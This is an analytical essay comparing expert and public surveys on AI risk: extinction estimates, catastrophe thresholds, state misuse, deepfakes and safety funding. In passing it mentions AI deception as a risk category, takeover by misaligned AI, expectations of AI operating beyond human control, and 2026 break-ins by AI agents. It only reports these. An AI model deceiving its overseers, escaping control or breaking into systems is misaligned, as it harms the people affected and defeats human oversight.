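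O'Donovan and colleagues object to the whole exercise because they think it treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain they are. Grace accepts that the forecasts are unreliable, but argues that every policy on AI relies on guesses about the future, whether or not anybody writes them down. She also says the survey refutes the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction. This is a much more modest use of the results than treating 5 percent as a measurement, and the evidence for it is good.

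### Who answers

Some researchers refused to take part in the AI Impacts survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* (2024) quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, who read the questions and declined because many of them came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. Some questions required respondents to assume that machines would eventually outperform humans at everything, which not every researcher accepts. Tim van Erven, who took part, regretted it because the questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face pointed out that AI Impacts hadn't included the leading conferences on AI ethics. AI Impacts has also received money from backers of effective altruism, a movement that aims to do as much good as possible and has spent a lot on reducing existential risk.

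Grace replies that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that about 95 percent of the people who started the survey finished it, so skeptics didn't leave when they reached the questions about extinction. Her best evidence is that participants who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median estimate of 5 percent for extinction or permanent disempowerment. These people are unlikely to have joined the survey to promote a cause.

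This largely answers the charge that the result came about because worried people were more likely to volunteer. The more direct questions about extinction also partly answer Dietterich's objection, because they didn't require anyone to assume that machines would surpass people, and researchers gave similar answers. Mitchell's objection is harder to answer. People who publish at ethics conferences might well rank bias higher and extinction lower, but we can't tell from the survey.

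Grace criticizes the UCL survey for its low response rate, which she puts at 4 percent, compared with 15 percent for hers. O'Donovan and colleagues put it at 7.6 percent, which matches the 7,595 people who started the survey out of the 99,516 the UCL team wrote to. But the team analyzed only 4,260 responses, or 4.3 percent. AI Impacts paid its participants and UCL didn't, which probably helps explain why Grace's survey had a higher response rate.

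Some samples are far more skewed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how people at a Harvard event on the subject answered a version of the AI Impacts question. Before the event, their median answer was between 40 and 60 percent, and their mean was 50.5 percent, compared with a mean of 16.2 percent for the AI researchers. Part of the gap may come from changes to the question and two more years of progress in AI, but people who attend an event on existential risk are likely to be worried about it already.

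In February 2026 the organizers of a meeting for leaders in AI safety surveyed attendees, and 59 agreed to share their answers. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 percent, and individual answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent. Someone who thought the risk was negligible would probably have chosen another job. Several also said they didn't consider disempowerment and extinction equally bad. One put extinction below 10 percent but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which might still leave a future worth having.

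Superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events, are at the other extreme. In a 2022 tournament, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38 percent, compared with 3 percent among the tournament's AI experts. It isn't obvious which group to trust. Superforecasters earned their reputations on questions that were answered within a few years, and that skill may not help much in predicting a century of technological change. AI experts know the technology better but have no such reputation, and some chose the field because they were worried about AI.

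### What counts as a catastrophe

Three more recent surveys covered disasters smaller than extinction. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) consulted 272 specialists in AI risk between September and November 2025, using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revise their answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in May and June 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* describes a survey of 111 national security practitioners, including current and former officials and military officers, between April 30 and July 15, 2026.

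The numbers are easy to confuse, because each survey draws the line in a different place.

| Who answered | What would have to happen | Their answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, at any time | Median 5% |
| Leaders in existential risk, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
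| National security practitioners, 2026 | AI causes at least 10 million deaths by 2050 | 40% of them gave it at least a 5% chance |
| Specialists in AI risk, 2025 | A particular AI risk causes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable harm by 2030 | At least a 10% chance for 18 of 24 risks |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 | Median 62% |

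The Delphi study produced the most striking headline, but its threshold for a catastrophe is one of the lowest. Each specialist took the risks they knew about and divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. On average they gave catastrophic outcomes 21.5 percent for dangerous AI capabilities, such as deception and designing weapons, and 21 percent for people using AI in weapons and cyberattacks. But either a million deaths or $100 billion in losses counted as catastrophic, and the two are very different. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion in damage. American regulators value preventing one death at more than $10 million, so by their standards $100 billion is equivalent to fewer than 10,000 deaths. A specialist who expected only extremely expensive hacking could reasonably have given a high number.

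Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a trial because some risks may already do that much damage every year. They acknowledge that the different kinds of catastrophe on their scale may not be equally bad.

The 24 risks overlap, so it would be a mistake to add them up. A single cyberattack, for example, could count under several of them. According to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the researchers warn against combining them into one figure. If 18 risks each had a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85 percent, but only if the risks were independent.

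The Forecasting Research Institute's 10 percent figure applies only if, by 2030, AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work. An expert who thinks this very unlikely can still give 10 percent, so the figure isn't that expert's overall estimate of the risk. The condition separates disagreement about how fast AI will improve from disagreement about how dangerous rapid improvement would be, which people usually mix up. The median expert attributes about two-thirds of the risk of a global catastrophe this century to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30 percent if it is slow.

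The national security survey also included a question about what level of risk people would accept to maintain American leadership in AI. Of those who answered this and also estimated the chance of a catastrophe, 61 percent put that chance at or above the level they would accept. Comparing the two answers is a better measure of how seriously people take a risk than a probability alone, because a 2 percent chance of ten million deaths may seem tolerable to one person and outrageous to another. A third of the practitioners also expected AI to be operating beyond human control within ten years, with no way to regain it.

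They weren't typical officials, however. The Future of Life Institute supported the survey, and 93 percent of the respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The survey also closed before the news of that summer's break-ins by AI agents. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, says she is sure the incidents would have influenced the results. The surveys of AI researchers are older still, so they don't cover how researchers reacted to what happened in 2026.

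### State misuse in the surveys

The clearest sign that experts worry about state misuse is that 73 percent of AI researchers were seriously concerned about authoritarian rulers. Most other surveys make this concern hard to find. UCL's list has no category for government surveillance or repression, and it describes malicious use as deliberate harm by "members of the public or criminals". Researchers who most feared their own government might have been counted under malicious use, privacy or the concentration of power, and the table of results doesn't show how many there were.

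In a survey of national security practitioners about threats to the United States, adversaries' misuse of AI came first, with 72 percent ranking it among the top three, and automated disinformation came second. About 87 percent thought AI could infer sensitive information from data that is public or for sale, but only 6 percent considered this a top-three threat. A government can also use this ability against its own citizens, as Anthropic argued in its dispute with the Pentagon, but people asked about threats to the nation have little reason to think of that.

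In the Delphi study, specialists each chose the three risks that concerned them most, and 23.5 percent chose the centralization of power, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8 percent. The study's definition of centralization covers any group that gains power through AI, including companies as well as governments.

Only the Forecasting Research Institute asked for a forecast about whole countries, namely how many of the world's ten largest economies will be authoritarian by 2040. The Economist Intelligence Unit currently classifies two of them, China and Russia, as authoritarian. The median expert expected little change overall, but gave roughly a 25 percent chance that the number will be at least four if AI progress is rapid. That would mean at least two more had stopped being democracies, from a group that includes the United States, Germany, Japan and India. Some forecasters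 argued that rapid progress would improve surveillance and censorship tools. Others could have accepted the forecast for different reasons, such as mass unemployment, so it doesn't only reflect expectations about AI-assisted repression.

Of the 59 leaders in existential risk who were asked where their community should direct more or less effort, 43 wanted more work on AI-enabled takeover by a small group of people. On a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more), the average was +0.78. The average for takeover by misaligned AI, the danger the field originally focused on, was −0.14.

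The question was about changes to current spending, so the answers don't show that attendees now consider takeover by humans more dangerous than misaligned AI. Somebody who thinks misaligned AI is the greater danger might still want extra money to go to a problem with fewer people working on it. The lean against misaligned AI also came almost entirely from people who expected human-level AI after 2032. One critic said that widely read essays by prominent people, which the organizers had recommended to attendees, had promoted the subject of takeover by humans. The organizers replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading them, and that attendees' own votes soon decided which essays got the most attention. Both could be true, and with 59 people from one community, a few influential essays could change the result noticeably.

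### Deepfakes and the public

Deepfakes rank near the top of almost every list, but usually as a source of false information. Neither AI Impacts' eleven scenarios nor UCL's categories include sexual images made without consent, the best-documented harm from deepfakes. Fraud was the main worry of only 0.9 percent of the researchers in the UCL survey. People asked about "AI" in general probably think of elections and fake news before they think of a teenager making sexual deepfakes on a phone.

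Forecasters expect fraud to grow. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, about twice the 2022 figure. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert expects losses of $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Many forecasters named deepfakes and personalized messages as reasons for the increase. All these figures include crimes committed without AI.

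The public shares the researchers' worry about false information. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 85 percent of people were concerned about misleading deepfakes, and in a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll of American voters that year, about 80 percent considered misinformation from AI an important concern. Question wording matters as much with the public as it does with experts. Gallup found that 75 percent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but only half of the people in the YouGov poll were concerned about AI replacing jobs, perhaps because people can expect job losses without worrying about them.

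The UCL team gave its researchers a list of possible harms that Britain's Office for National Statistics had used with the public. Both groups chose the same top three: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth choice was worse customer service, while the researchers' was less contact between people.

The two groups disagree much more about the benefits. About 36 percent of the British public thought AI couldn't have a positive effect on people's lives, compared with fewer than 1 percent of the researchers. Americans show a similar divide. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 51 percent of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, compared with 15 percent of AI experts.

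The Forecasting Research Institute found in mid-2026 that experts considered AI more dangerous than the public did. Members of the public gave a 35 percent chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, while experts gave 62 percent and superforecasters 70 percent. Experts can be enthusiastic about AI even if they expect it to cause deaths, and people can dislike it because they expect little benefit from it.

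### What the lists leave out

Neither AI Impacts' eleven scenarios nor the Delphi study's 24 risks include punishment by a future AI. This suggests that the surveys' designers didn't consider it worth asking about, but there is no data on what participants would have said.

UCL's open question is better evidence, because people could write anything. None of the categories resembles Roko's basilisk. The smallest category contains 0.1 percent of the answers, or about four people, so the UCL team created categories even for very few responses. The existential risk category could still include a handful of people who feared the basilisk, and others might have been too embarrassed to mention it. But if it were a common worry among AI researchers, it would almost certainly have appeared.

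Most of them may never have heard of the thought experiment, so their silence doesn't show that they considered and rejected it. The 2016 survey of LessWrong readers is better evidence of considered rejection, since about three-quarters of them knew the thought experiment and most rejected the argument. Neither kind of survey can settle whether the argument is sound, because counting opinions doesn't reveal mistakes in reasoning.

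Harm to AI systems themselves was one of the Delphi study's 24 risks, but the study measured it poorly. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, including physical injury, financial loss and damage to democracy, and none of them was harm to an AI. The researchers told specialists to adapt the column for human and civil rights, which many found difficult. When asked who was responsible, some specialists thought of harm to AI systems and others of harm to humans. Saeri and colleagues left the ratings out of their charts and warn that the low scores don't mean the specialists thought the subject unimportant. A survey measuring this concern would have to ask separately how likely it is that AI systems can suffer and how bad it would be if they did.

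### Where people and money go

How people spend their time and money can be a better guide to what they take seriously than their answers to polls. By one count, AI safety had about 400 full-time-equivalent workers in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025, roughly 600 of them in technical research. The number of safety papers at major machine learning conferences grew more than a hundredfold between 2019 and 2026.

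The field has grown but is still small. AI Impacts alone found contact details for about 20,000 researchers who had published at six venues. Governments don't spend much either. The American and British testing bodies have about $90 million a year between them.

These counts mostly cover people and organizations that call their work AI safety, so they leave out much of the effort on other concerns. In January 2024 Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that Meta had about 40,000 people working on safety and security. Most of them don't work mainly on deepfakes, but even a small fraction of them would outnumber everyone in the AI safety counts. Banks pay for fraud detection, police forces investigate sexual images of children, and civil liberties lawyers challenge government surveillance. Nobody seems to have added up how much of this work concerns AI.

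Spending also depends on donors' priorities, and the size of the AI safety field partly reflects those of a few donors, such as Open Philanthropy. Opponents of state surveillance have to compete with the governments that buy it. If a rich donor began to worry about face recognition, the number of people working on its risks could double even if no one else became more concerned.

In 2023, 70 percent of the AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts said society should give AI safety research a higher priority than it did, up from 49 percent in 2016. AI Impacts also asked them about Stuart Russell's argument that advanced AI might give people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want. More than half called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but they generally didn't think working on it now was more valuable than working on other problems in AI.
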